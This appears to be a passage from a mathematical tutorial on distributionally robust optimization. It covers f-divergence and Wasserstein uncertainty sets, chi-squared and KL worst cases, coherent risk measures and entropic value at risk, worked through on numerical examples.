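The derivative of a convex function never decreases, so an outcome with a higher loss never has a lower ratio. For the smooth generators, f*′(0) = 1, so outcomes with a loss above η gain weight and those with a loss below η lose weight. This is why Duchi and Namkoong describe the method as optimizing performance on the tail, meaning the examples on which a model does badly.

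The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the worst case grows with the radius. For the five losses λ is 2, so raising the radius from 0.25 to 0.26 adds about 0.02 to the worst case. If λ = 0, a larger radius adds nothing, because the worst case has already reached the largest loss that P allows.

When f* has a corner, as it does for total variation, the formula does not determine the ratio for outcomes at the corner, because the derivative there can take a range of values. The other conditions (the ratios must average 1 and satisfy the divergence constraint) determine how much weight those outcomes get.

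In the dual form the loss appears only inside an average under P, so two decisions whose losses have the same distribution under P have the same worst-case value, even if they do badly on different outcomes. Shapiro studies this property under the name law invariance. For example, if one decision loses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five equally weighted occasions and another loses 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, their worst-case values are equal. A decision maker who knows that the first occasion is more likely than the others to recur cannot express this through the radius and has to change the centre.

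### A constraint or a penalty

Instead of limiting the divergence, one can subtract a multiple of it from the expected loss. For a fixed λ > 0, the penalized worst case is

sup over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] − λ D_f(Q‖P) } = inf over η of { E_P[λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + η }.

The right-hand side is the dual form without the term λρ or the minimization over λ. Minimizing λρ plus the penalized worst case over all λ therefore gives the constrained value. If θ and λ together minimize the constrained problem, the same θ minimizes the penalized problem with that λ, so the two methods can produce the same decision.

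The constraint and the penalty are not interchangeable, however, because the matching λ depends on the radius, the losses and the data. The five-loss decision has a value of 3 under the constraint and 3 − 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 under the penalty with λ = 2. A decision with a constant loss of 2.7 has the value 2.7 under both, so it is better than the five-loss decision under the constraint and worse under the penalty.

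The units of the loss also matter. Doubling every loss, as a change of currency might, doubles the constrained worst case from 3 to 6. The penalized value at λ = 2 rises from 2.5 to 5.73 instead of 5, because the losses double while λ stays the same. Anyone who uses a penalty has to rescale λ along with the losses.

The guarantees differ as well. A constraint bounds the expected loss by one number for every distribution in the ball and gives no bound outside it. A penalty gives the bound

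E_Q[ℓ] ≤ penalized value + λ D_f(Q‖P)

for every Q that P allows, and this bound becomes weaker as Q moves away. For the five losses at λ = 2, it is 2.5 plus twice the divergence. At a divergence of 0.25 the bound is 3, the same as the constrained worst case. The penalty suits a decision maker who has no natural maximum for the shift, but λ is harder to interpret than a radius.

### Coherent risk measures

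A risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain loss. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed in 1999 that a sensible risk measure should have four properties, and called a measure with all of them coherent:

- If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger.
- Adding a fixed amount to a loss adds the same amount to its risk.
- Multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
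- The risk of the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their risks.

The worst-case expected loss over a ball has all four properties. The first three hold for the expected loss under each Q and carry over to the maximum. The last holds because the sum is evaluated under a single distribution, while each loss on its own can have a different worst distribution. The two five-occasion decisions above show how diversification can lower the worst case. Each has a worst case of 3 at a chi-squared radius of 0.25, but together they lose 4 on every occasion, so the worst case of their sum is 4, less than the 6 from adding the two worst cases.

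Conversely, Kuhn and colleagues explain that any coherent risk measure that satisfies a continuity condition equals the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. A decision maker who accepts the four properties is therefore doing distributionally robust optimization, though the set need not be an f-divergence ball. Some popular measures do come from such balls. For example, Love and Bayraksan obtain conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, from a generator that equals 0 up to a maximum ratio and is infinite beyond it. The penalized worst case is not coherent because it fails the third property.

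Someone who trusts P but dislikes large losses can arrive at the same R_f(P) as someone who is indifferent to risk but distrusts P. The mathematics does not determine which attitude justifies a particular radius.

### Outcomes that are not in the sample

The support restriction matters most when the ball is centred on an empirical distribution. The restricted ball then contains only reweightings of the sample, so the worst-case expected loss cannot exceed the largest observed loss. A normal distribution gives positive density to every real number, so a ball around it can contain distributions with much more weight on extreme values.

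For continuous data such as incomes or temperatures, the true distribution P0 gives probability zero to any finite set of values, so it lies outside every restricted ball around the sample, whatever the radius. The min-max guarantee therefore does not apply directly. R_f(P̂n) may still be close to R_f(P0), or exceed the true expected loss with high probability, but proving either requires a separate statistical argument.

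The generalized definition of an f-divergence lifts the support restriction for only some generators. Love and Bayraksan classify divergences by whether they can "suppress" or "pop" a scenario. A divergence can suppress a scenario if its ball can contain distributions that give no weight to an outcome with positive nominal probability, which requires f(0) to be finite. It can pop a scenario if its ball can contain distributions that give weight to an outcome with zero nominal probability, which requires f′(∞) to be finite.

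| | Can add unseen outcomes | Cannot add unseen outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Can drop seen outcomes** | Total variation, squared Hellinger | KL, chi-squared |
| **Cannot drop seen outcomes** | Reverse KL, Neyman chi-squared | Jeffreys |

Swapping the arguments of a divergence exchanges the two properties, so a symmetric divergence has both or neither. Love and Bayraksan use "χ²-distance" for the Neyman version, so their table appears to give chi-squared the opposite properties.

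Under chi-squared, outcomes lose all their weight one by one as the radius grows, starting with the lowest loss. In the five-loss sample, the loss of 0 reaches zero weight at a radius of 0.25 and the loss of 1 at about 0.47. Under KL, every outcome keeps some weight until the radius reaches log 5, where all but the largest loss drop to zero weight at once.

Among the unseen outcomes, only the one with the largest loss can gain weight, because the divergence is the same whichever unseen outcomes receive the probability. In the dual form, η + λf′(∞) must be at least the largest loss among all possible outcomes instead of the largest observed one. The worst-case expected loss therefore depends on a list of possible outcomes that someone has to supply. With a total variation radius of 0.1, it is 2.4 for the five losses if no other outcomes are possible, 3 if a loss of 10 is possible, and 102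 if a loss of 1,000 is possible.

Love and Bayraksan tested the classification on a small electricity planning problem in which the planner chooses the capacity of two generators before learning demand and availability. They used six scenarios, each observed once, and set the radius by a large-sample formula for a 95% confidence region, which gives about 0.92 on the scale used here. The chi-squared worst case put zero probability on three scenarios and 0.64 on the costliest one. The KL worst case dropped no scenarios and put 0.72 on the costliest, while the reverse KL worst case put 0.78 on it. The worst-case costs for the three divergences were within 1% of each other. They then treated the costliest scenario as unobserved and set the radius to about 1.11, because one fewer observation remained. The reverse KL worst case still gave that scenario a probability of 0.63. Six observations are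 far too few for a large-sample formula, so these radii are only illustrative, but the experiment shows how much probability an unseen scenario can receive.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that the highest probability this kind of ball allows for an unseen point is exactly 1 − e^(−ρ), which is 0.67 at a radius of 1.107 and about 0.095 at a radius of 0.1. This limit is the same however far the point is from the data. They proved a similar result for f-divergences in general and concluded that such balls are a poor tool for judging how likely an unseen observation is.

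Love and Bayraksan advise against divergences that can drop scenarios when the scenarios come from high-quality observations. They find dropping scenarios more acceptable when the data are poorly sampled or based on opinion, and adding scenarios useful when experts can name plausible ones that the data lack. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) applies these criteria to ride demand, where surveys or local knowledge may reveal scenarios missing from GPS traces. The advice is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is not based on a comparison of how well the resulting decisions perform.

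### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves, so its distributions can include new outcomes close to the observed ones. Let c(z, x) be the cost of moving a unit of probability from the observed outcome x to the outcome z. The worst case over the ball of radius ρ also has a dual form, which holds under mild conditions:

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ sup over z of { ℓ(z) − λ c(z, X) } ] }.

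Namkoong derives it for finitely many outcomes with the same Lagrangian method. The unknowns are now the amounts of probability that move from each outcome to each other outcome. For a given multiplier λ, all the probability at x moves to the z that maximizes the loss at z minus λ times the transport cost from x to z.

In the simplest version of the five-loss example, the outcome is the loss itself and the cost is the distance moved. At λ = 1, moving a point up by one unit adds 1 to both the loss and the cost, so the inner maximum equals the original loss. The dual value is 2 + ρ, or 2.1 for a radius of 0.1, whether the largest possible loss is 10 or 1,000. The same increase in the largest possible loss raises the total variation worst case from 3 to 102, though the two radii are in different units.

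With a Wasserstein ball, the inner maximization searches over all possible data points for every observation. Namkoong points out that this maximization is almost always non-concave, even for simple linear models, so evaluating the worst case is intractable in general. An f-divergence ball requires only the losses at the observed points, which a model produces anyway. However, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) showed in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* that under mild assumptions the Wasserstein problem becomes a finite convex program, and often a linear one. Kuhn and colleagues add that in logistic regression, and in many other linear prediction models, the Wasserstein worst case equals the average loss plus a regularization term, so training takes little more computation than usual.

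Wasserstein balls also require a meaningful distance between outcomes. Such a distance is natural for images, where an attacker may change each pixel imperceptibly, but there is no obvious distance between two hospital patients who differ in age, diagnosis and postcode. An f-divergence requires no distance and suits population shifts in which the same kinds of people appear in different proportions.

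Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, combine f-divergences with optimal transport to train classifiers against deliberately altered inputs. Their divergence considers every way to reweight P and then move the reweighted points to produce Q, and takes the smallest sum of the reweighting's f-divergence from P and the transport cost. The dual form is the f-divergence formula with ℓ replaced by the inner maximum from the Wasserstein formula. Training then generates altered examples and gives more weight to those with the highest losses. Birrell and Shen cite experiments in which adding the reweighting made classifiers more robust than training on altered examples alone, but the method must still solve or approximate the inner maximization for every training example.

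## Chi-squared balls and the Cressie-Read family

For a chi-squared ball with a small enough radius, the worst-case expected loss equals the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the loss. The same formula holds to first order for every ball with a smooth generator. Cressie-Read balls of order k above 1 share a simple dual form, in which k determines how much weight the largest losses get.

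### The chi-squared worst case

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under P, and write the likelihood ratio as L = 1 + u. The average of u must be 0, and the chi-squared constraint ½E_P[u²] ≤ ρ limits the standard deviation of u to √(2ρ). The change in expected loss is the covariance between the likelihood ratio and the loss, so

E_P[L·ℓ] = μ + E_P[u(ℓ − μ)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the product of the two standard deviations. This gives

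R_f(P) ≤ μ + √(2ρσ²).

The two sides are equal if u is proportional to ℓ − μ and uses the whole radius, which means

L = 1 + √(2ρ)·(ℓ − μ)/σ.

This L defines a distribution only if it is nowhere negative. Its lowest value occurs at the smallest loss, so the closed form is exact as long as

ρ ≤ σ² / (2(μ − smallest loss)²).

For the five losses 0 to 4, μ and σ² are both 2, so the limit is 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25. At that radius the formula gives the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the earlier table and a worst case of 2 + √(2 × 0.25 × 2) = 3.

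A shorter dual form confirms this value. For the chi-squared divergence, minimizing the general dual form over λ leaves

R_f(P) = inf over η of { √(1 + 2ρ) · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]) + η },

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the excess of the loss over η, or zero if there is none. At η = 0, the average squared excess is (0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/5 = 6, and the value is √(1.5 × 6) + 0 = 3. At η = −1 it is 3.06 and at η = 1 it is 3.05. The variable η now marks the loss at and below which the worst case gives no weight. In the general dual form η was 2 for the same problem, because there it marked the loss whose ratio is 1.

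### When weights reach zero

Above a radius of 0.25, the formula for L would give the loss of 0 a negative weight. The worst case instead leaves that loss at zero weight and reweights the other four. Let π be the probability under P of the outcomes that keep some weight. Relative to P restricted to those outcomes, the same chi-squared calculation applies with a smaller radius:

ρ′ = (π(1 + 2ρ) − 1)/2.

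At ρ = 0.4, π is 0.8 and ρ′ is 0.22. The losses 1 to 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, so the worst case is 2.5 + √(2 × 0.22 × 1.25) = 3.24. Applying the formula to all five losses gives 3.26, which is still a valid upper bound.

The difference can be much larger when one outcome is unusually good. Suppose the loss of 0 improves to −10. The mean falls to 0 and the variance rises to 26, so at ρ = 0.25 the mean-plus-standard-deviation formula rises from 3 to 3.61, even though the decision has improved. The true worst case stays at 3, because the worst-case distribution gives that outcome no weight. An unusually bad outcome doesn't cause this problem. For example, if the loss is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the formula is exact up to a radius of 4.5, where the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the loss of 10.

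Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that for losses in an interval of length M, the increase over the mean is at least √(2ρσ²) − 2Mρ and at most √(2ρσ²). For the five losses at ρ = 0.4, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. It becomes useful when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because the gap between the bounds is then of order 1/n, while the increase is of order 1/√n. They also show that for bounded losses that are not constant, the increase equals √(2ρσ²) with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows.

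They value the worst case as a convex substitute for a penalty on the standard deviation, which is generally not convex in the decision even when the loss is. In their example, the loss is the error |θ − X| of a forecast θ, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.75 at θ = 0 and 1.41 at every θ of 2 or more. It is not convex in θ, because a convex function cannot rise and then level off. Kuhn and colleagues note that even simple problems with a mean-variance objective can be NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known for them.

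### The expansion for small radii

Since every smooth divergence is close to chi-squared when the ratios are near 1, the worst case over any smooth ball approaches the chi-squared formula as the radius shrinks:

R_f(P) = μ + √(2ρσ²) + o(√ρ),

where o(√ρ) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with √ρ. The proof for a bounded loss with σ > 0 needs a bound from each side.

For the lower bound, take the likelihood ratio L = 1 + a(ℓ − μ)/σ with small a > 0. Because the loss is bounded, L is close to 1 everywhere, and the f-divergence is ½a² up to a relative error that vanishes as a → 0. The ball therefore contains such a distribution with a = √(2ρ), up to a relative error that vanishes as ρ → 0, and its expected loss is μ + aσ.

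For the upper bound, any choice of λ and η in the dual form will do. Take η = μ and λ = σ/√(2ρ). The numbers s = (ℓ − μ)/λ are then all close to 0, where the conjugate is f*(s) ≈ s + ½s². The average of λf*(s) is approximately

λ·E_P[s] + ½λ·E_P[s²] = 0 + σ²/(2λ) = ½√(2ρσ²).

The term λρ also equals ½√(2ρσ²). Adding both terms to η = μ gives μ + √(2ρσ²), which matches the lower bound. If σ = 0, the loss is constant, so no reweighting can change its mean.

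Kuhn and colleagues prove this expansion as a Taylor theorem for worst-case expectations. In their scaling the penalty is √r·σ, with r = 2ρ. They note that the loss must be bounded unless the generator grows superlinearly. With reverse KL, for example, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius if the loss is unbounded above.

The expansion also holds for samples from an unbounded distribution if the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove this for every smooth f-divergence and require only a finite variance. A finite variance is enough because the largest of n losses then grows more slowly than √n, so the worst-case ratios still approach 1. Their result covers some dependent data, such as stationary time series, and they use it to build confidence bounds.

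For Cressie-Read divergences, carrying the dual calculation one term further shows where the balls begin to differ. The next term is

(2 − k)·γσρ/3,

where γ is the skewness of the loss, positive when rare large losses stretch the upper tail. The term is zero for chi-squared, and for a positively skewed loss it is larger the smaller k is. The table compares the five evenly spread losses with a single rare loss of 10, which has probability 0.1 and is otherwise 0.

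| Divergence | Five losses, ρ = 0.01 | Five losses, ρ = 0.25 | Rare loss, ρ = 0.01 | Rare loss, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (k = 0) | 2.20 | 2.96 | 1.48 | 4.19 |
| KL (k = 1) | 2.20 | 2.97 | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Chi-squared (k = 2) | 2.20 | 3.00 | 1.42 | 3.12 |
| Cressie-Read, k = 4 | 2.20 | 2.98 | 1.38 | 2.44 |

The choice of divergence barely matters for the five losses, which have no skewness. For the rare loss at ρ = 0.25, the mean is 1 and the increase ranges from 1.44 to 3.19, depending on the divergence.

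The penalized problem adds a multiple of the variance, instead of the standard deviation, to the mean. With a fixed penalty λ on divergence, the worst-case a maximizes aσ − ½λa², so a = σ/λ and the penalized value is approximately μ + σ²/(2λ). For the five losses at λ = 2, this formula gives exactly the earlier value of 2.5, because no chi-squared weight is negative.

### Worst-case sensitivity

The coefficient of √ρ in the expansion measures how fragile a decision is. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it the worst-case sensitivity and define it as the limit of

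(worst-case expected loss − expected loss) / g(ρ)

as ρ falls to 0. Here g describes how fast the increase grows with the radius. For smooth f-divergences g(ρ) = √ρ, and the sensitivity is √(2σ²/f″(1)), or √2·σ on the scale used here.

For the five losses, the sensitivity is 2 and the chi-squared worst case is 2 + 2√ρ for ρ up to 0.25. A decision with a constant loss of 2.4 has sensitivity 0. The min-max rule therefore selects the five-loss decision for radii below 0.04 and the constant-loss decision for larger radii.

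Gotoh and colleagues argue that this term is a second objective, although researchers have treated it only as a penalty and judged robust decisions only by their expected loss. A decision maker can plot expected loss against sensitivity for a range of radii and then decide how much extra expected loss to accept for lower sensitivity. If the plot shows that robustness requires a large increase in expected loss, that may be a reason to change the problem itself. In their inventory example, a contract that lets the seller return unsold stock reduces the sensitivity directly.

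Other sets measure other kinds of spread. For total variation, the increase is proportional to ρ, and the sensitivity depends only on the gap between the largest and smallest losses. For a Wasserstein ball based on average distance, the sensitivity is the steepest rate at which moving an observation can raise the loss. In the inventory problem, this rate is the same for every order between the smallest and largest observed demand, so the order stays the same over a large range of radii. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that one should choose the set according to the kind of spread that matters, since reducing one sensitivity can increase another.

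Sensitivity is a limit at radius zero, so it cannot distinguish between smooth divergences. It is 4.24 for the rare loss under all four divergences in the table, although their worst cases at ρ = 0.25 differ widely.

*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) splits the sensitivity in two for Bayesian models, which describe uncertainty about their parameters with a posterior distribution. The worst-case cost is approximately the expected cost plus one term for errors in the posterior and one for errors in the model given its parameters. With smooth divergences, the posterior term is the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values, so it can be small even when the parameters are very uncertain, if the expected cost hardly depends on them.

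### The dual form for orders above 1

For a Cressie-Read divergence of order k > 1, let k* = k/(k − 1). Duchi and Namkoong, in their 2018 paper on uniform performance, minimize the general dual form over λ and obtain

R_k(P) = inf over η of { c_k(ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) + η }, with c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

The expression multiplied by c_k(ρ) is the norm of order k* of the excess losses. For k = 2, k* is also 2 and the formula becomes the chi-squared one.

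A short argument shows why this is an upper bound. Recall that the ball contains exactly the distributions with E_P[L^k] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. For any η,

E_P[L·ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)₊].

Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, bounds the last average by (E_P[L^k])^(1/k) times the norm of the excess losses. The first factor is at most c_k(ρ). Equality holds only if L is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ raised to the power 1/(k − 1). The worst-case ratio is therefore proportional to the excess loss for k = 2, to its square for k = 1.5, and to its cube root for k = 4.

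The worst case is finite only if the loss has a finite moment of order k*. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−2.5), so the second moment is finite but the third is not. The chi-squared worst case is then finite, but the worst case for k = 1.5, where k* = 3, is infinite at every positive radius.

### Why a smaller order gives a larger ball

Because a smaller k makes the generator less steep at large ratios, the ball can put more weight on rare events. At ρ = 0.25, the largest probability that the ball allows for an event with a nominal probability of one in 10,000 is:

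| Order k | Largest probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 4.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 0.72% |
| 4 | 0.13% |

Duchi and Namkoong therefore say that the ball shrinks and the worst case becomes less conservative as k rises. This description concerns rare outcomes and does not hold for every loss at equal radii. For example, the five-loss worst case at ρ = 0.25 is higher for chi-squared than for KL, because dropping a small loss adds half as much divergence under chi-squared.

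A ball of smaller order contains a ball of larger order if its radius is large enough. For example, the chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 requires E_P[L²] to be at most 1.5. Because log E_P[L^s] is convex in s and equals 0 at s = 1, E_P[L^1.5] is then at most √1.5, or about 1.225, so the order-1.5 ball of radius 0.30 contains this chi-squared ball. The reverse fails for continuous distributions, because an order-1.5 ball of any positive radius includes distributions that concentrate on rare events and have arbitrarily large chi-squared divergence.

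At a fixed radius, c_k(ρ) tends to 1 as k grows, and the ball shrinks towards P. If the radius grows with k to keep c_k(ρ) equal to a constant c, the moment constraint becomes L ≤ c in the limit, which defines the uncertainty set of CVaR. Smaller values of k protect against distributions that put more weight on rare losses, but below k = 2 the worst case becomes harder to estimate from a sample.

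## Kullback-Leibler balls and exponential reweighting

In the worst case over a KL ball, the weight of an outcome grows exponentially with its loss. The likelihood ratio is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), where the number λ > 0 controls how strongly the reweighting favours high losses. The worst-case expected loss is

R_KL(P) = inf over λ > 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ }.

### Deriving the formula

The KL conjugate is f*(s) = e^s − 1, so the general dual form minimizes

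λ E_P[exp((ℓ − η)/λ)] − λ + λρ + η

over λ and η. For a fixed λ, the derivative with respect to η is zero when E_P[exp((ℓ − η)/λ)] = 1, which means η = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The first two terms then cancel, and η + λρ remains. The worst-case ratio f*′((ℓ − η)/λ) becomes

L = exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

Let Q_λ be the distribution with this ratio. If one loss exceeds another by λ, its ratio is e times as large.

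Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the formula for discrete and continuous nominal distributions, including cases where the loss is unbounded. They point out that Q_λ has a density whenever P does, whereas many worst-case distributions in robust optimization, such as Scarf's, are concentrated on a few points. For convex losses, the robust decision comes from a single minimization over θ and λ, which has one variable fewer than the general dual form.

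### The variational formula

Write D for the KL divergence. For every Q with a finite divergence from P,

E_Q[ℓ] − λD(Q‖P) = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] − λD(Q‖Q_λ).

To check this, split log(dQ/dQ_λ) into log(dQ/dP) − log(dQ_λ/dP) and average under Q. The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when Q = Q_λ. Setting Y = ℓ/λ and taking the largest value over Q gives

log E_P[exp(Y)] = sup over Q of { E_Q[Y] − D(Q‖P) }.

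This is the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula, named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. It is also called the Gibbs variational formula, a name from physics, where the probability of a state in a Gibbs distribution falls exponentially with its energy.

The identity also proves the worst-case formula without a Lagrangian. Every Q in the ball has D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, so E_Q[ℓ] is at most λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ for every λ > 0. Equality holds for Q_λ if D(Q_λ‖P) = ρ.

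A companion formula expresses the divergence itself as a maximum over functions of the outcome:

D(Q‖P) = sup over Y of { E_Q[Y] − log E_P[exp(Y)] }.

Any choice of Y therefore gives a lower bound. For the biased and fair coins, setting Y to 1 for heads and 0 for tails gives 0.8 − log((e + 1)/2) = 0.180, slightly below the true divergence of 0.193. The best choice is Y = log L. The classical versions of both formulas cover bounded functions. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, extend them to unbounded functions for which E_P[exp(t|Y|)] is finite for every t.

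### Finding λ for the five losses

The derivative of the dual value with respect to λ is ρ − D(Q_λ‖P). The minimum is therefore at the λ for which the divergence of Q_λ equals the radius. Since the divergence falls as λ rises, a search can raise λ when the divergence is too large and lower it when the divergence is too small. For the five losses and ρ = 0.25, halving the interval between 1 and 2 gives the following trials:

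| Trial λ | Divergence of Q_λ | Expected loss under Q_λ | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 3.45 | 3.092 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 2.91 | 2.975 |
| 1.5 | 0.345 | 3.13 | 2.987 |
| 1.75 | 0.270 | 3.01 | 2.973 |
| 1.83 (final) | 0.250 | 2.97 | 2.972 |

The trial at λ = 2 places the worst case between 2.91 and 2.975. The lower bound holds because Q_λ lies inside the ball, and the dual value gives the upper bound.

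At the solution, 1/λ is about 0.546, so each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by e^0.546, or about 1.73. The new weights are 0.051, 0.087, 0.151, 0.261 and 0.450.

For small λ, exp(ℓ/λ) can overflow. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest loss from every loss before exponentiating and add it back to the result. If the largest loss has probability at least e^(−ρ) under P, the infimum equals that loss and is the limit as λ falls to 0.

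Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) solve the one-variable problem by Newton's method in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*. They use past records to learn which action to take for each person, such as how to encourage a voter to turn out, when the next city may differ from those in the records. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) instead rewrites the whole decision problem with exponential-cone constraints, which standard solvers accept.

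### Normal, exponential and yes-or-no losses

If the loss is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] equals μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²), and the dual value is

μ + σ²/(2λ) + λρ.

The minimum is at λ = σ/√(2ρ), so the worst case is μ + σ√(2ρ). This matches the small-radius expansion for smooth divergences, but here it is exact at every radius. Multiplying a normal density by exp(ℓ/λ) raises its mean by σ²/λ and leaves its variance unchanged, so the worst-case distribution is normal with mean μ + σ√(2ρ) and standard deviation σ. If the mean and variance are both 2, as they are for the five losses, a radius of 0.25 raises the mean to 3.

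Hu and Hong extend this to a portfolio whose loss is a weighted sum of jointly normal quantities. The worst-case distribution shifts their means but keeps their covariances. The robust portfolio therefore minimizes the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the loss's standard deviation, which is easy with standard solvers.

An exponential loss remains exponential under the worst-case reweighting, with a larger mean. If the original mean is 1, the new mean m solves m − 1 − log m = ρ. At ρ = 0.25 this gives 1.88, compared with 1.71 for a normal loss with the same mean and standard deviation. The exponential value is larger because the exponential distribution has a heavier upper tail.

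When the loss is 1 if a bad event occurs and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of the event. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, works out this case, using gains instead of losses. The worst case multiplies the probability of every outcome inside the event by the same factor, and does likewise outside it. If the event has nominal probability p, its worst-case probability q solves

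q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ,

with q above p, until p reaches e^(−ρ) and q reaches 1. Since q rises with p, the decision with the lowest nominal probability of failure also has the lowest worst-case probability. Hu and Hong conclude that a decision maker who only wants to make failure as unlikely as possible can ignore the ball.

The ball does matter when there is a limit on the probability of failure. Hu and Hong calculate that keeping the worst-case probability at or below 5% requires a nominal probability of at most 2.5% for a radius of 0.01, 0.27% for 0.1 and about 4 in 100 billion for 1. A radius that seems moderate for an average loss can therefore be extremely demanding for a rare event.

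### Entropic value at risk

Finance arrived at the same formula through tail probabilities. The value at risk at level α is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α. Chernoff's inequality bounds a tail probability for any number a and any λ > 0:

P(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a/λ) · E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The right-hand side equals α when

a = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λ log(1/α),

so this a is an upper bound on the value at risk. Amir Ahmadi-Javid proposed the smallest such bound over λ as a coherent risk measure in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, is the KL worst-case expected loss with ρ = log(1/α). A level of 5% corresponds to a radius of about 3.0, and a radius of 0.25 to a level of 78%.

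EVaR is also an upper bound on CVaR at the same level. The likelihood ratio L of the worst-case distribution Q for CVaR never exceeds 1/α, so the average of log L under Q is at most log(1/α), and Q lies in the KL ball. For a normal loss at the 5% level, the value at risk is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, CVaR is 2.06 and EVaR is 2.45.

EVaR depends on every loss, whereas CVaR depends only on those in the tail. Suppose the loss of 0 in the five-loss sample improves to −10. At the 78% level, CVaR stays at 2.54, because the loss of 0 was already outside the worst 78%, but EVaR falls from 2.97 to 2.79. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, consider this an advantage, since CVaR can be the same for two portfolios even when one never loses more than the other and often loses less. They also found that optimizing EVaR took about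 as long as optimizing CVaR, and less time for large samples. The number of variables grows with the sample size in the usual linear program for CVaR but not in the EVaR problem, although each evaluation of the EVaR objective still averages over all the observations.

Any formula for EVaR is also a formula for the KL worst case. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) gives formulas for several distributions, including the exponential, gamma and Poisson. These formulas use the Lambert function, which solves equations such as the one for m above.

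Hu and Hong connect EVaR to constraints on the probability of failure. Requiring a loss to be at most 0 with probability at least 95% usually leads to a non-convex problem. A well-known convex substitute, the Bernstein approximation of Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro, requires the EVaR at the 5% level to be at most 0. Hu and Hong observe that this is equivalent to requiring the expected loss to be at most 0 for every distribution in a KL ball of radius 3.0. The substitute is stricter than the original constraint.

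### The penalized version in economics

For KL, the penalized worst case is λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. In Hansen and Sargent's work, the fictitious opponent changes the distribution of the random shocks that move an economy from one period to the next, and incurs a penalty of λ per unit of KL divergence. Economists call the resulting ranking of decisions multiplier preferences, and insurers use the same expression to set premiums.

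Minimizing the penalized value is equivalent to minimizing E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], an ordinary expectation of a transformed loss. The penalized value of a sum of independent losses is also the sum of their penalized values. The constrained worst case is not additive in this way. For two independent normal losses, each with standard deviation σ, the worst case of the sum exceeds its mean by √2 · σ√(2ρ), while the separate worst cases exceed their means by a total of 2σ√(2ρ).

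A fixed λ can be too small for the penalized value to be finite. If the loss is the square of a normal shock with mean 0 and variance σ², a common choice in control problems, E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is finite only for λ above 2σ². Otherwise the penalized value is infinite for every decision that leaves the shock in place. The constrained version avoids this problem because it minimizes over λ.

### Heavy tails

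Hu and Hong prove that the worst case over a KL ball of any positive radius is infinite unless E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is finite for at least one λ > 0. This condition holds for bounded, normal and exponential losses, but fails for lognormal losses, which are common in models of asset prices and insurance claims.

Suppose ℓ = e^Z, where Z is standard normal under P. For any λ, exp(e^z/λ) grows much faster than the normal density of z shrinks, so the expectation is infinite. An explicit alternative shows what the ball contains. Let Q be the distribution under which Z is exponential with mean 1. The loss then exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x ≥ 1, and its mean is infinite. The KL divergence of Q from P is

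E_Q[−Z + ½ log(2π) + ½Z²] = −1 + 0.919 + 1 = 0.919.

Mixing 1% of Q into P, as in the earlier argument about small balls, gives a distribution that lies in the KL ball of radius 0.01 and has an infinite mean. Over a chi-squared ball of the same radius, the worst-case mean is only 1.95, compared with a nominal mean of 1.65.

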